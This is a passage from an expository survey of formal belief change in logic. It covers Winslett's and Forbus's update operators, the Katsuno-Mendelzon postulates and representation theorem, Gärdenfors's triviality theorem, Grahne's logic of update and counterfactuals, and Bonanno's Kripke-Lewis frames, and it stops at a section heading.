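*Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (Winslett 1988) introduced the best-known operator of this kind to replace a method by Ginsberg and Smith. Their method stores a list of sentences about the world and, after an action, keeps as many of them as the action's effect allows. Winslett objected that a small change in the list may not be a small change in the world.

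Her example is Aunt Agatha's living room, which has two ventilation ducts in the floor. Agatha asks her robot to put the television on one of the ducts, then specifies duct 1, and finally asks the robot to take it off duct 1. The sentence "the television is on duct 1 or duct 2" remains on the list from the first request. Under Ginsberg and Smith's method, it follows that the television is on duct 2, although it could just as well be on the floor.

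Winslett's possible models approach instead minimizes the change in each world. Let Diff(w, v) be the set of atoms on which worlds w and v differ. A φ-world v is closest to w if no φ-world u has Diff(w, u) as a proper subset of Diff(w, v). The updated worlds are all the φ-worlds closest to at least one world in [K].

For the robot in room B, w2 leads to itself, since b is already true there. The candidates for w3 are w4, which differs from it only in b, and w2, which differs from it in both atoms, so w3 leads to w4. This gives the correct result, {w2, w4}.

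Forbus's operator, from 1989, counts the atoms that change instead of comparing sets, which can make a difference once there is a third light, in room C. Suppose all three lights are off, and somebody then presses either the switch for A's light or the switch that controls both B's and C's. Winslett's operator keeps both outcomes. Forbus's keeps only the one where A's light comes on, because it changes one atom rather than two, so the agent becomes convinced that the person pressed the switch for A, even though nothing in the story supports this.

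Comparing sets of changes also causes difficulties when some atoms depend on others. In Agatha's room, an object on a duct blocks it, and the room is stuffy if both ducts are blocked. The television is on duct 1, the bird cage is on duct 2, and a newspaper and a magazine are on the floor. When the robot moves the television to the floor, we expect everything else to stay where it is. In that outcome, duct 1 is no longer blocked and the room is no longer stuffy. If the newspaper also moves onto duct 1, the duct stays blocked and the room stays stuffy, but the newspaper's location changes. Neither set of changes contains the other, so the update allows both outcomes. It allows six in all, including some in which the bird cage moves to duct 1. Winslett rules out all but the expected outcome by giving priority to keeping locations fixed.

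Priorities help only if we know which atoms to protect. Herzig (2005), in *On updates with integrity constraints*, discusses a lamp that is lit exactly when two switches are in the same position. Both switches are up, and somebody turns the first one down. Either the lamp goes out, or the second switch also moves and the lamp stays lit. Each outcome changes two atoms, so neither Winslett's comparison nor Forbus's count rules out the second outcome. Both methods lack the information that the lamp depends causally on the switches and not the reverse.

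The operator is also hard to compute. Slota and Leite (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of Semantic Rule Updates Based on SE-Models*, cite a result by Eiter and Gottlob that deciding whether the updated beliefs imply a given sentence is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP and co-NP. If all the sentences are Horn formulas, the problem is co-NP-complete.

### The postulates (U1) to (U9)

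Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates describe the whole family of such operators. As with (R1) to (R6), the language is finite and a single sentence κ expresses the agent's beliefs. κ is complete if it is true in exactly one world.

- (U1) κ ⋄ φ implies φ. The agent comes to believe the input.
- (U2) If κ implies φ, then κ ⋄ φ is equivalent to κ. An input that the agent already believes changes nothing.
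- (U3) If κ and φ are both consistent, then so is κ ⋄ φ. (R3) demands a consistent result even when κ is inconsistent.
- (U4) If κ is equivalent to κ′ and φ to φ′, then κ ⋄ φ is equivalent to κ′ ⋄ φ′. Wording makes no difference.
- (U5) (κ ⋄ φ) ∧ ψ implies κ ⋄ (φ ∧ ψ). If a world is a possible outcome for φ and ψ is true in it, then it is also a possible outcome for φ ∧ ψ.
- (U6) If κ ⋄ φ implies ψ and κ ⋄ ψ implies φ, then κ ⋄ φ is equivalent to κ ⋄ ψ. Two inputs that each guarantee the other have the same outcome.
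- (U7) If κ is complete, then (κ ⋄ φ) ∧ (κ ⋄ ψ) implies κ ⋄ (φ ∨ ψ). From a single starting world, a possible outcome for each of two inputs is a possible outcome for their disjunction.
- (U8) (κ ∨ κ′) ⋄ φ is equivalent to (κ ⋄ φ) ∨ (κ′ ⋄ φ). An agent who is unsure which of two descriptions fits can update each and join the results.
- (U9) If κ is complete and (κ ⋄ φ) ∧ ψ is consistent, then κ ⋄ (φ ∧ ψ) implies (κ ⋄ φ) ∧ ψ. This optional postulate is (R6) for agents with one open world.

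(U2) is much weaker than its counterpart for revision, (R2), which applies whenever the input is compatible with the agent's beliefs. (U2) does not apply to the robot's visit because the agent did not already believe b.

(U8) has no counterpart among the AGM postulates, which never relate one belief set to another. If we know how an agent would update by b when it believes that both lights are on, and how it would when it believes that both are off, (U8) determines how it would update when it believes only that the lights match.

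The restriction to complete κ in (U7) is necessary. If the agent believes that the lights match, then under Winslett's operator, updating by "B's light is off" gives {w1, w3} and updating by "A's light is on" gives {w1, w2}, so w1 is a possible outcome of both updates. But the agent already believes the disjunction of these inputs, so by (U2) updating by it must give {w2, w3}, which excludes w1. World w1 is the nearest world to w2 where B's light is off and the nearest world to w3 where A's light is on, but w2 and w3 already satisfy the disjunction, so each is its own nearest world for that update.

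(U9) needs the same restriction, as the robot example shows. Let φ be a tautology and ψ be b. Updating by φ leaves w2 and w3 open, and b is true in w2. Without the restriction, (U9) would require the update by b to leave only w2 open.

Forbus's operator satisfies (U9), but Winslett's does not. Suppose all three lights are off and φ is true in exactly 100, 010 and 011. Winslett's operator keeps 100 and 010 but drops 011, because 010 changes only the second light while 011 changes the second and third. Now let ψ be false in 010 and true in the other two worlds. Of the two outcomes for φ, only 100 satisfies ψ, so (U9) requires 100 to be the only outcome for φ ∧ ψ. But Winslett's operator also keeps 011, because with 010 excluded, no remaining world changes only some of the lights that 011 changes.

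### The representation theorem for update

Give each world w its own preorder ≤w, which ranks all worlds by their closeness to w. Such an assignment is faithful if w is strictly closer to itself than any other world is. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that an operator satisfies (U1) to (U8) if and only if there is a faithful assignment of partial preorders such that, for every κ and φ,

[κ ⋄ φ] = the union, over all w in [κ], of the minimal φ-worlds under ≤w.

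If (U9) replaces (U6) and (U7), the same theorem holds with total preorders.

In their version, Slota and Leite add that partial orders, which allow no ties, can produce the same updates as partial preorders. Whether a world is minimal depends only on which worlds are strictly ahead of it, so we can treat tied worlds as incomparable without changing any update.

The argument that the postulates force this form starts with (U8). In a finite language, κ is equivalent to a disjunction of sentences that each describe one world in [κ]. By applying (U8) repeatedly, we can update κ by updating each of these sentences separately and joining the results with "or". The operator's results for single worlds therefore determine its result for every κ, and the result for one world in [κ] cannot depend on which other worlds are in [κ].

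We still need a ranking for a single world w. As in the proof for revision, we can use sentences that are true in exactly two worlds. We rank u strictly ahead of v if updating w by the sentence for u and v leaves only u. If w is one of the two, it already satisfies the sentence, so by (U2) the update leaves only w, and the ranking is faithful.

The ranking is also transitive. Suppose u is ahead of v and v is ahead of x, and update w by a sentence true in exactly these three worlds. If v were in the outcome, (U5) would also put it in the outcome for the pair u, v, but v is not in that outcome because u is ahead of it. For the same reason, x cannot be in the outcome, because v is ahead of it. (U3) requires the outcome to be nonempty, so it contains only u. This outcome satisfies the sentence for the pair u, x, and any outcome for that pair satisfies the sentence for all three worlds. (U6) therefore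 makes the two outcomes the same, so u is ahead of x.

The last step is to show that the minimal φ-worlds are exactly the ones the operator selects. If v is in the outcome for φ, then by (U5) it is still in the outcome when φ is narrowed to v and any one other φ-world, so no other φ-world is ahead of v. Conversely, if v is a φ-world and no other φ-world is ahead of it, then v is in the outcome for each of these pairs. By (U7), v is also in the outcome for the disjunction of all the pairs, which is equivalent to φ.

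The other half of the theorem is easier. An operator built from rankings satisfies (U8) because it takes a union over worlds, and (U2) because a world that satisfies the input is the closest such world to itself. Areces and Becher check the remaining postulates one at a time, with arguments much like those for revision.

### Monotony and inconsistent beliefs

In the earlier example, the agent believes that A's light is off and that B's and C's match, so it considers worlds 000 and 011 possible. Winslett's and Forbus's operators give the same result here.

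| Open world | Closest a-world | Closest (a ∧ ¬c)-world |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 100 | 100 |
| 011 | 111 | 110 |

Updating by a gives 100 and 111, the same as Dalal's revision. Updating by a ∧ ¬c gives 100 and 110, whereas revision dropped 110 because it is farther than 100 from the believed worlds. Update ranks the candidates separately for each believed world, so it keeps 110, the closest candidate to 011. This is the right answer if, for example, somebody has gone into rooms A and C, turned A's light on and made sure that C's was off. B's light is as it was before, so the agent should still have no opinion about it.

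Because the updated worlds are a union over the open ones, if one agent's open worlds are a subset of another's before an update, they are still a subset afterwards. In terms of belief sets, if H ⊆ K, then H ⋄ φ ⊆ K ⋄ φ. This property is called monotony, and revision lacks it. *Unified Semantics for Revision and Update or the Theory of Lazy Update* (Becher 1995) illustrates the failure with Tweety. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a pet, and hears that it does not fly, concludes that it is a cat or a dog. Someone who also believes that Tweety is a normal bird starts with all of the first person's beliefs, but concludes instead that it has a broken wing.

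Areces and Becher prove that no operator satisfying (K∗1), (K∗4) and (K∗5) can be monotone if the language has two independent sentences. To apply their argument to the two lights, suppose one agent believes just that A's light is on, another believes just that B's is on, and a third believes that both are on. The lights have not changed, and all three agents learn that they are not both on. The first agent must conclude that only A's is on, and the second that only B's is. Under monotony the third would have to hold both conclusions, which contradict each other. If the agents instead use Winslett's update, each ends with w1 and w4 open and believes that exactly one light is on, so no conflict arises.

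Update also cannot repair inconsistent beliefs, whereas revision by any consistent input restores consistency. If [K] is empty, there is no world to start from, so the union is empty too. (U2) has the same consequence, because an inconsistent κ implies every input and so must stay unchanged.

A less obvious drawback is that an update never eliminates a starting point. If φ is consistent, every open world has at least one closest φ-world and so contributes to the result, even if φ could hardly have come about from that world. The agent therefore learns nothing about how things were before the change.

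### Disjunctive inputs

Suppose both lights are off, and the robot turns on at least one of them. The input is a ∨ b, which is true in w1, w2 and w4. Reaching w2 takes two changes, and either one alone would make the input true, so Winslett's operator excludes w2. The agent concludes that exactly one light is on, as if the "or" were exclusive, although the robot could have turned on both. The effect depends on the starting world. In an example from Slota and Leite, an agent believes p and that q and r have the same truth value, and updates by q ∨ r. The result leaves open that q and r are both true, but only because the agent already considered that world possible and it satisfied the input.

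Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Madalinska-Bugaj, in *The PMA and Relativizing Change for Action Update*, add an objection to (U2). If an agent knows p and somebody performs an action whose only guaranteed effect is p ∨ q, then by (U2) the agent goes on believing p. Doherty and colleagues argue that knowledge of the old state then makes an unpredictable action predictable. For example, if A's light is on and the robot resets both switches, guaranteeing only that at least one light will be on, the agent has no reason to think that A's light is still on.

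Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, compared ten update operators and found that the majority violated most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. They mostly blame the postulates, and think only one of those violated is worth keeping. They also hold that an operator should not treat "or" as exclusive, and they consider only two of the ten satisfactory. According to Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier (2008), in *Compositional Belief Update*, Herzig and Rifi reject (U2), (U5) and (U6), regard (U7) as unimportant, and keep (U1), (U3), (U4) and (U8). They therefore keep the world-by-world form of update but not the postulates that turn it into a ranking.

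One popular argument against (U2) is weaker than it looks because it relies on updating by a tautology. Delgrande and colleagues take an example from earlier work in which an agent believes that a coin shows heads (p). Somebody tosses the coin out of sight, so the agent should now believe only p ∨ ¬p, but (U2) requires it to keep believing p. By (U4), which Herzig and Rifi accept, updating by any tautology must give the same result, so an agent that gave up p here would also have to give it up on hearing that it is either raining or not. Delgrande and colleagues' own operator handles the toss because it updates by p and by ¬p separately and joins the results, but it violates (U4). The robot that resets two switches is a better counterexample, since a ∨ b is not a tautology.

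The operator that Doherty and colleagues propose handles this case and still satisfies (U4). It finds the atoms on which the truth of the input depends, drops everything the agent believed about them, keeps what the old beliefs imply about all other atoms, and adds the input. Updating by a ∨ b, from any starting beliefs about the two lights, then leaves w1, w2 and w4 possible. The first step has to ignore redundant atoms. For example, (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b) contains b but is equivalent to a, so updating by it should not remove the agent's beliefs about B.

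This operator violates (U2), (U5), (U6) and (U7). The last three fail because different inputs release different atoms. The input a ∨ b lets both lights vary, while b lets only B's light vary, so no single ranking of worlds around w3 can produce both responses. Doherty and colleagues show that weaker versions of these three postulates hold when the sets of released atoms match suitably.

Not everyone concluded that the postulates should be abandoned. In *Updating Knowledge Bases with Disjunctive Information*, Zhang and Foo (1996) propose two methods for disjunctive inputs, prove them equivalent for propositional knowledge bases, and state that both satisfy the postulates. But no method that satisfies (U5) can preserve both the inclusive "or" and the persistence of A's light. Suppose both lights are off and an operator keeps w2 as a possible outcome of a ∨ b. Since w2 also satisfies b, (U5)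 makes it a possible outcome of b alone. An agent who learns only that B's light has been turned on could then no longer conclude that A's is still off.

Which to give up depends on what the input stands for. (U2) and the exclusive result are both right for a robot that checks the rooms and turns on a light only if it finds none on. A robot that resets every switch needs Doherty and colleagues' operator. The sentence a ∨ b describes what both robots achieve, but not which lights they touched. Doherty and colleagues infer that from the atoms in the input, which is a guess, though often a sensible one. *Propositional update operators based on formula/literal dependence* (Herzig, Lang and Marquis, 2013) refines the guess by having the agent forget individual literals (atoms or their negations) on which the input has a negative influence, and it allows extra information about which literals persist.

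### Infinite languages

With infinitely many atoms, the postulates no longer guarantee that rankings exist. Areces and Becher prove this with an operator that satisfies all of them, including (U9), but comes from no assignment of total preorders. Fix an arbitrary world v. The operator leaves beliefs alone if they already imply φ. Otherwise it works as follows for consistent φ:

- If φ is true in v and false in only finitely many open worlds, those worlds all move to v, and the other open worlds stay.
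- If φ is false in v, or false in infinitely many open worlds, every φ-world becomes open.

If φ is true at v, an agent whose only open world makes φ false moves to v. Any ranking that produces this result must place v closest to that world. If the agent instead has infinitely many open worlds, all of which make φ false, each alone would lead to v. The union of the results should therefore contain only v, but the operator opens every φ-world.

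(U8) does not exclude this because it joins two belief sets at a time. Repeated applications combine only finitely many, so (U8) does not constrain how updating an infinite set of worlds relates to updating its individual members. Areces and Becher replace it with a postulate (IU8) that covers any number of belief sets at once: if K is the intersection of the sets Hᵢ, then K ⋄ φ is the intersection of the sets Hᵢ ⋄ φ. Peppas and Williams had proposed the same postulate for first-order theories. With (IU8), the representation theorem holds again, provided each ranking satisfies the limit assumption. The change should be uncontroversial, since anyone who accepts (U8) has no obvious reason to reject its extension to infinitely many belief sets.

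### Inputs that some worlds cannot reach

(U1) and (U3) together assume that the change described by the input could have happened from every open world. Aravanis and Koutras adapt an example from Fermé and colleagues in which this is false. A cup is in one of three conditions:

- on the table, full and intact
- on the floor, empty and intact
- on the floor, empty and broken

A robot receives the instruction to move the cup to the table and fill it. A broken cup cannot hold anything and cannot become whole again. From the third world, an operator that satisfies the postulates may lead to a world where the cup is broken and full. Adding "if the cup is broken, it is empty" to the input does not help, because that leaves only worlds where the cup is intact, as if the robot had mended it. We need a constraint on transitions between worlds, which no sentence about the final world can express.

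Fermé and colleagues give each world w a set C_w of credible successors, which always includes w itself, and select the closest φ-worlds within C_w. If C_w contains no φ-worlds, credibility-limited update drops w. This preserves (U1) but violates (U3), since the agent may be left with no open worlds. The consistent variant keeps w unchanged instead, so the agent may not come to believe φ.

Aravanis and Koutras object that both policies treat the instruction as all or nothing, when the robot could still put the broken cup on the table. In their selective version, each world w has a function f_w that replaces the input φ with a weaker sentence, and the operator selects the closest credible worlds where f_w(φ) is true. The function must meet four conditions: φ implies f_w(φ), equivalent inputs have equivalent replacements, applying f_w twice gives the same result as applying it once, and f_w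 leaves φ unchanged if w has a credible φ-successor. For the broken cup, they choose "the cup is on the table" as the replacement.

| Kind of update | Outcome for the broken cup |
|---|---|
| Katsuno and Mendelzon's | on the table, full and broken |
| Credibility-limited | none, since the agent drops this world |
| Consistent credibility-limited | on the floor, empty and broken |
| Selective | on the table, empty and broken |

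Aravanis and Koutras prefer the selective outcome, which is right when the input is an instruction. If the input is instead a report that the cup is now on the table and full, the agent should infer that the cup was never broken, and credibility-limited update gives this result. By dropping a world, the agent learns about the past from the present, which ordinary update does not allow.

The selective framework also leaves the modeller to choose the replacement, because the four conditions on f_w do not favour "the cup is on the table" over other candidates. For example, the sentence "either the cup is on the table and full, or it is on the floor, empty and broken" also follows from the instruction, and using it would leave the broken cup where it was. Aravanis and Koutras use replacements of this kind to recover the consistent variant as a special case. To get the intended outcome, the modeller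 must already know that the robot would carry out the part of the instruction that it can.

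## Conditionals and belief change: Gärdenfors's triviality theorem and Grahne's logic

Revision and update both determine what an agent would believe if it came to accept φ. Conditionals such as "if φ, then ψ" seem to concern much the same thing, so logicians have tried to explain belief change and conditionals in terms of each other. This works well for update, but for revision the most obvious way of connecting the two leads to a contradiction.

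### Accepting a conditional, and its truth at a world

In a footnote written in 1929, Frank Ramsey imagined two people arguing about "If p will q?" when neither knows whether p. They add p hypothetically to what they know, Ramsey thought, and argue about q on that basis. As Lindström recounts in *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals*, Robert Stalnaker extended the idea in 1968 to antecedents that a person disbelieves. One adds the antecedent, makes whatever adjustments consistency requires, and then considers whether the consequent is true. If we write φ > ψ for "if φ, then ψ", the Ramsey test for belief sets is:

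φ > ψ ∈ K if and only if ψ ∈ K ∗ φ.

One of Lindström's examples is "if the butler did not do it, then the gardener did". A detective who blames the butler should accept this conditional if they would blame the gardener on learning that the butler is innocent.

If φ is compatible with K, then revising K by φ is the same as expanding K by φ, and the agent accepts φ > ψ exactly when it believes φ → ψ. The agent who thinks the two lights match therefore accepts "if B's light is on, so is A's". The results of the Ramsey test can differ from those of the material conditional only when the agent disbelieves the antecedent.

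David Lewis's condition concerns truth at a world rather than acceptance by an agent. Lewis begins *Counterfactuals* with the claim that kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails. He takes this to mean that they topple over in every possible state of affairs where they have no tails and which otherwise resembles the actual one as closely as possible (Arregui 2025). Formally, let f be a selection function, where f(w, [φ]) is the set of φ-worlds closest to w. Then φ > ψ is true at w if and only if f(w, [φ]) ⊆ [ψ].

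These two conditions can give different results. If closeness depends on how many lights differ, the b-world closest to w3 (both off) is w4 (only B's on). "If B's light were on, A's would be too" is therefore false at w3, although it is true at w2 (both on). The agent who thinks the lights match considers w2 and w3 possible, so it does not believe this sentence, even though it accepts "if B's light is on, so is A's".

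Drawing on earlier work with Rabinowicz, Lindström distinguishes epistemic from ontic conditionals. Epistemic conditionals express how we would change our beliefs given new information, whereas ontic conditionals are about what would be the case if the world were different. For example, a detective may have good reason to accept that if the butler did not do it, the gardener did, but no reason to think that if the butler hadn't done it, the gardener would have, because without the butler there might have been no murder.

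### Gärdenfors's theorem

Gärdenfors presented the theorem in *Belief revisions and the Ramsey test for conditionals* (1986). He treats conditionals as ordinary members of belief sets, which is enough to make revision monotone. Suppose K ⊆ H and ψ ∈ K ∗ φ. By the Ramsey test, φ > ψ is in K, so it is also in H. By the Ramsey test again, ψ ∈ H ∗ φ. Hence K ∗ φ ⊆ H ∗ φ.

But AGM revision is not monotone, as we saw with the three agents who learn that the lights are not both on. The same conflict arises for any two sentences p and q that are independent, meaning that all four combinations of their truth values are possible. In Lindström's example, p is "it is raining in Uppsala" and q is "it is snowing in Lund". When the input is ¬(p ∧ q), (K∗4) and (K∗2) put p ∧ ¬q into the revision of Cn(p) and q ∧ ¬p into the revision of Cn(q). If revision were monotone, the revision of Cn(p, q) would have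 to contain both of these sentences, which contradict each other, but (K∗5) requires it to be consistent.

In a language without conditionals, the argument shows only that revision is not monotone, which is consistent with AGM. Once conditionals are added, the Ramsey test requires revision to be monotone, but it also changes what a belief set must contain. K must include φ > ψ for every ψ in K ∗ φ, and Cn(p) lacks many of these conditionals. The proof therefore needs three belief sets that satisfy the Ramsey test, with the first two still contained in the third.

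Gärdenfors obtains them by assuming that every expansion of a belief set is itself a belief set. Let K be a belief set that includes conditionals and is compatible with all four combinations of truth values for p and q. By the assumption, K + p, K + q and K + (p ∧ q) are also belief sets, so they must pass the Ramsey test. Expansion never removes a sentence, so K + (p ∧ q) contains everything in K + p and K + q, and the contradiction follows as before.

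(K∗3) and (K∗4) equate revision by a compatible sentence with expansion, which makes the assumption look harmless. If those postulates apply to conditionals as well as to factual sentences, K + p is K ∗ p whenever p is compatible with K. It follows that an agent who learns a fact compatible with its beliefs can never give up a conditional, which is much less obvious.

Logicians call the result a triviality theorem because it allows only systems too simple to contain three such belief sets. A language with a single atom, for example, has only two worlds, while the proof needs at least three, one each for p ∧ q, p ∧ ¬q and q ∧ ¬p.

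Small changes to the premises mostly fail to avoid triviality. In *Variations on the Ramsey test* (1987), Gärdenfors derived further triviality results for modified versions of the test. Makinson showed in *The Gärdenfors impossibility theorem in non-monotonic contexts* (1990) that a version of the theorem still holds even if the background logic allows new premises to cancel old conclusions.

### Replies to the theorem

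Gärdenfors thought that either the Ramsey test or (K∗4) had to go, and he gave up the test. One can instead keep the test and drop (K∗4). An agent who believes only that it is raining in Uppsala may then give up that belief on hearing that it is not both raining there and snowing in Lund, which blocks the first step of the proof. But (K∗4) also requires the agent who sees the photograph of room B to conclude that both lights are on. Without a replacement for (K∗4), an agent could discard beliefs that the new information gives it no reason to doubt.

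Isaac Levi rejected a different premise, that conditionals can belong to belief sets, because he held that they have no truth values. On his view, an agent can still accept φ > ψ because its revision of K by φ contains ψ, but K itself contains only factual sentences. The inclusion of Cn(p) in Cn(p, q) then implies nothing about which conditionals the two agents accept, so monotony does not follow.

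Leitgeb (2010), in *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality*, examines conditionals of this kind, which describe nothing and have only the inferential role that the Ramsey test gives them. Leitgeb builds ranked-world models that satisfy natural postulates for revision, and uses them to identify which assumptions fail in three versions of Gärdenfors's theorem.

Lindström points out that Levi's version gives no method for evaluating a conditional that contains another conditional. Lindström therefore keeps the idea that conditionals express propositions, but holds that the proposition an epistemic conditional expresses depends on the speaker's beliefs. Consider "If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French". Someone who knows that Bizet was French, but does not know Verdi's nationality, can say this truly. Someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian should instead say "If Bizet and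 Verdi were compatriots, Bizet was Italian".

On this view, an agent can gain a factual belief, lose none, and still have to give up a conditional. Suppose someone expects calm weather and accepts that if there is a storm tomorrow, the old oak will still stand. They then learn that the oak has termites. This is compatible with all their earlier factual beliefs, but they should probably give up the conditional.

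The same happens with rain and snow. Someone who has learned only that it is raining in Uppsala accepts "if it is not both raining in Uppsala and snowing in Lund, then it is raining in Uppsala". Someone who has learned only that it is snowing in Lund accepts the conditional with the same antecedent and the consequent "it is snowing in Lund". Someone who has learned both facts cannot accept both conditionals, because revising their beliefs by the antecedent would then make those beliefs inconsistent. So this third person has all the factual beliefs of the other two, but not all their conditionals.

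Lindström considers the objection that one could restore the contradiction by simply assuming that the full belief sets, conditionals included, are contained in one another. The derivation would then only prove that assumption false. This seems the most convincing part of the reply, and one can accept it without accepting Lindström's account of what conditionals mean.

That account shows that the Ramsey test and the AGM postulates can hold together. Lindström gives each belief state a system of Grove spheres and uses the same spheres to evaluate conditionals at every world the agent considers possible. The postulates then hold for propositions, though not for every sentence. Even (K∗2) can fail when the input is a conditional, because the conditional may express a different proposition after the agent's beliefs change.

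### Grahne's logic of update and counterfactuals

Grahne (1998), in *Updates and Counterfactuals*, puts the conditional and the update operator into one language, so that κ ⋄ φ is itself a sentence. The axioms mention only the conditional. Two rules of inference, which Grahne calls Ramsey's Rules, connect it with update:

- From κ → (φ > ψ), infer (κ ⋄ φ) → ψ.
- From (κ ⋄ φ) → ψ, infer κ → (φ > ψ).

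The sentence κ expresses everything the agent believes, so the agent accepts φ > ψ if κ → (φ > ψ) is a theorem. Together, the rules make it a theorem exactly when the agent's beliefs, updated with φ, imply ψ. This is the Ramsey test with update in place of revision.

The rules follow from Lewis's truth condition and the definition of update. The set [κ ⋄ φ] is the union of the sets f(w, [φ]) for all worlds w in [κ]. This union is contained in [ψ] if and only if each f(w, [φ]) is, and f(w, [φ]) ⊆ [ψ] means that φ > ψ is true at w. So κ ⋄ φ implies ψ exactly when φ > ψ is true at every world in [κ].

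Grahne concludes that Gärdenfors's theorem applies to revision but not to update. The rules still imply monotony, but update is monotone anyway and does not satisfy (K∗4), so the proof cannot continue after its first step. For example, an agent who believes only p considers a (p ∧ q)-world possible. Updating by ¬(p ∧ q) may replace that world with one where p is false, so the agent need not keep p.

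Conditionals can also be ordinary beliefs here, because their truth at a world does not depend on what the agent believes. On Lewis's reading, "if there were a storm, the oak would still stand" is false in any world where termites have weakened the tree too much for it to survive a storm. Someone who has not ruled out such worlds does not believe the conditional, so learning about the termites does not make them give it up.

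Bonanno reports that Grahne's logic without the two rules is Lewis's system VCU. V is the basic logic of conditionals that Lewis evaluates with nested spheres around each world. C stands for centering, which requires each world to be strictly closest to itself, as in Katsuno and Mendelzon's faithful assignments. U stands for uniformity, which requires that if one world is within reach of another, the same worlds are within reach of both. Uniformity holds automatically when every world ranks all the others.

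Nested spheres correspond to total preorders, so VCU fits Forbus's operator but not Winslett's. In VCU, if φ > χ is true and φ > ¬ψ is false, then (φ ∧ ψ) > χ is true. This rule is the counterpart of (U9) for conditionals, and Winslett's operator violates both in the example with three lights.

Grahne's result shows that the Ramsey test itself is not the source of the contradiction. The test works if the kind of belief change matches the kind of conditional. But the result concerns ontic conditionals, so it does not rescue Ramsey's original idea. The detective's "if the butler did not do it, then the gardener did" is about what to conclude from new evidence, and update is the wrong operation for that.

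### Update and the conditional as inverse operators

Ryan and Schobbens, whose work Bonanno also reviews, explain the Ramsey rules in terms of modal logic. A universal modality applied to a sentence is true at a world if the sentence is true at all related worlds, while an existential modality requires it to be true at only one. They show that the counterfactual is a universal modality, that update is an existential one, and that the relations for the two modalities are inverses.

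The two lights provide a small example. Fix the input b and draw an arrow from each world to the closest b-world.

| World | Arrow leads to | b > a |
|---|---|---|
| w1 (only A on) | w2 | true |
| w2 (both on) | w2 | true |
| w3 (both off) | w4 | false |
| w4 (only B on) | w4 | false |

To evaluate b > a at a world, we follow its arrow forwards and check whether A's light is on there. To find out whether a world is possible after an update by b, we follow the arrows that lead to it backwards and check whether any starts at a world that was possible before. If the agent initially believes that the lights match, w2 is possible after the update because of the arrow from w2 to itself, and w4 because of the arrow from w3.

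Tense logic has a similar pair of operators, "it will always be the case that" and "it was once the case that". If the streets will always be wet after it rains, then they are wet whenever it has once rained, and conversely. Ryan and Schobbens argue that the Ramsey rule merely expresses this relationship between a relation and its inverse.

Postulates for update then become principles about conditionals:

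- (U1) becomes the principle that φ > φ is true at every world.
- (U2) becomes the principle that if φ is true at a world, φ > ψ is true there exactly when ψ is.
- (U3) becomes the principle that if φ is consistent, φ > ψ and φ > ¬ψ are never both true.

None of this requires the arrows to come from a ranking. In a finite language, any operator that satisfies (U8) and leaves inconsistent beliefs inconsistent has a matching conditional, including the operator that Doherty and colleagues designed for the robot that resets both switches. Under that operator, the input a ∨ b leads from w2 to w1, w2 and w4, so (a ∨ b) > a is false at w2 even though a ∨ b and a are both true there. The matching conditional therefore violates centering and is not one of Lewis's conditionals. In *The Ramsey Test as an inference rule*, Crocco and Herzig found that the minimal logic supporting the two rules can be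 based on Ck, a basic conditional logic due to Chellas that is much weaker than VCU.

### A conditional logic for revision

Giordano and colleagues developed a conditional logic for AGM revision itself. The points in their models are best thought of as states, because two of them can agree on all the facts while the agent's beliefs differ. The selection function also determines what the agent believes, so there is no separate belief relation. At state s, the agent believes φ if φ is true at every state in f(s, [⊤]), where ⊤ is any tautology.

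Their axioms divide the states into groups. At each state, the agent considers possible exactly the states in the same group, and a conditional is true either at every state in a group or at none. Every AGM revision system corresponds to a model of this logic. The converse holds for models that meet the covering condition, which requires every consistent sentence to be true at some state. Bonanno calls this a strong condition.

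The logic avoids triviality because belief sets that contain conditionals are never properly included in one another. Suppose one agent believes φ and another does not. Then ⊤ > φ is true throughout the first agent's group and false throughout the second's, so the second agent believes ¬(⊤ > φ). The first agent lacks this belief even if it has all the second's factual beliefs, so the Ramsey test does not force monotony on their factual beliefs.

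Bonanno objects to two consequences of this design. First, an agent can never be wrong, because the actual state always belongs to the group the agent considers possible. These models therefore cannot represent the agent who stands outside the rooms in w1 and wrongly thinks that the lights match. Second, all the states in a group must have the same closest φ-states. This suits revision, where the photograph leads from both w2 and w3 to w2, but it excludes the robot's visit, where w2 leads to itself and w3 leads to w4.

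## Bonanno's Kripke-Lewis frames

Bonanno's own models avoid both restrictions by keeping the agent's beliefs separate from the closeness of states. They represent beliefs with Saul Kripke's semantics for modal logic and evaluate conditionals with Lewis's semantics, so Bonanno calls the underlying structures Kripke-Lewis frames. These frames can represent both revision and update.

### Beliefs and closest states

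A frame consists of a set S of states, a belief relation ℬ and a selection function f. Bonanno calls any set of states an event.

For each state s, the belief relation gives the set ℬ(s) of states that the agent considers possible when s is the actual state. The relation must be serial, meaning that ℬ(s) is never empty, so the agent's beliefs are always consistent. They can be false, because s need not belong to ℬ(s). Bonanno also does not require transitivity or euclideanness, two common conditions in logics of belief. Together they require ℬ(t) to equal ℬ(s) for every t in ℬ(s), which ensures that the agent is never wrong about its own beliefs. None of the theorems below needs either condition.

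The selection function takes a state s and a non-empty event E, and gives the set f(s, E) of states in E that are closest to s. It must meet three conditions:

- f(s, E) is not empty.
- f(s, E) is contained in E.
- If s is in E, then s is in f(s, E).

The third condition is called weak centering. It allows other states to be as close to s as s itself, whereas centering, which Lewis's system VCU requires, would make s the only member of f(s, E).

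A model adds a valuation, which assigns to each atomic sentence the event where it is true. We can then write [φ] for the set of states where φ is true. The agent's initial belief set K at s consists of the sentences true throughout ℬ(s), and the central rule determines the changed belief set, K ∘ φ:

ψ ∈ K ∘ φ if and only if f(s′, [φ]) ⊆ [ψ] for every s′ in ℬ(s).

By Lewis's truth condition, f(s′, [φ]) ⊆ [ψ] means that φ > ψ is true at s′. So ψ is in the changed belief set exactly when the agent at s believes "if φ, then ψ".

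Let the outcome O(E) be the union of the sets f(s′, E) for all s′ in ℬ(s), the set of states the agent considers possible. Then K ∘ φ consists of the sentences true throughout O([φ]). Katsuno and Mendelzon's update also has this form, since it takes each world the agent considers possible separately and combines the results. Grove's spheres surround the agent's beliefs as a whole, but revision still fits this form because Bonanno allows closeness to depend on what the agent believes.

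### One belief relation for the photograph and the robot

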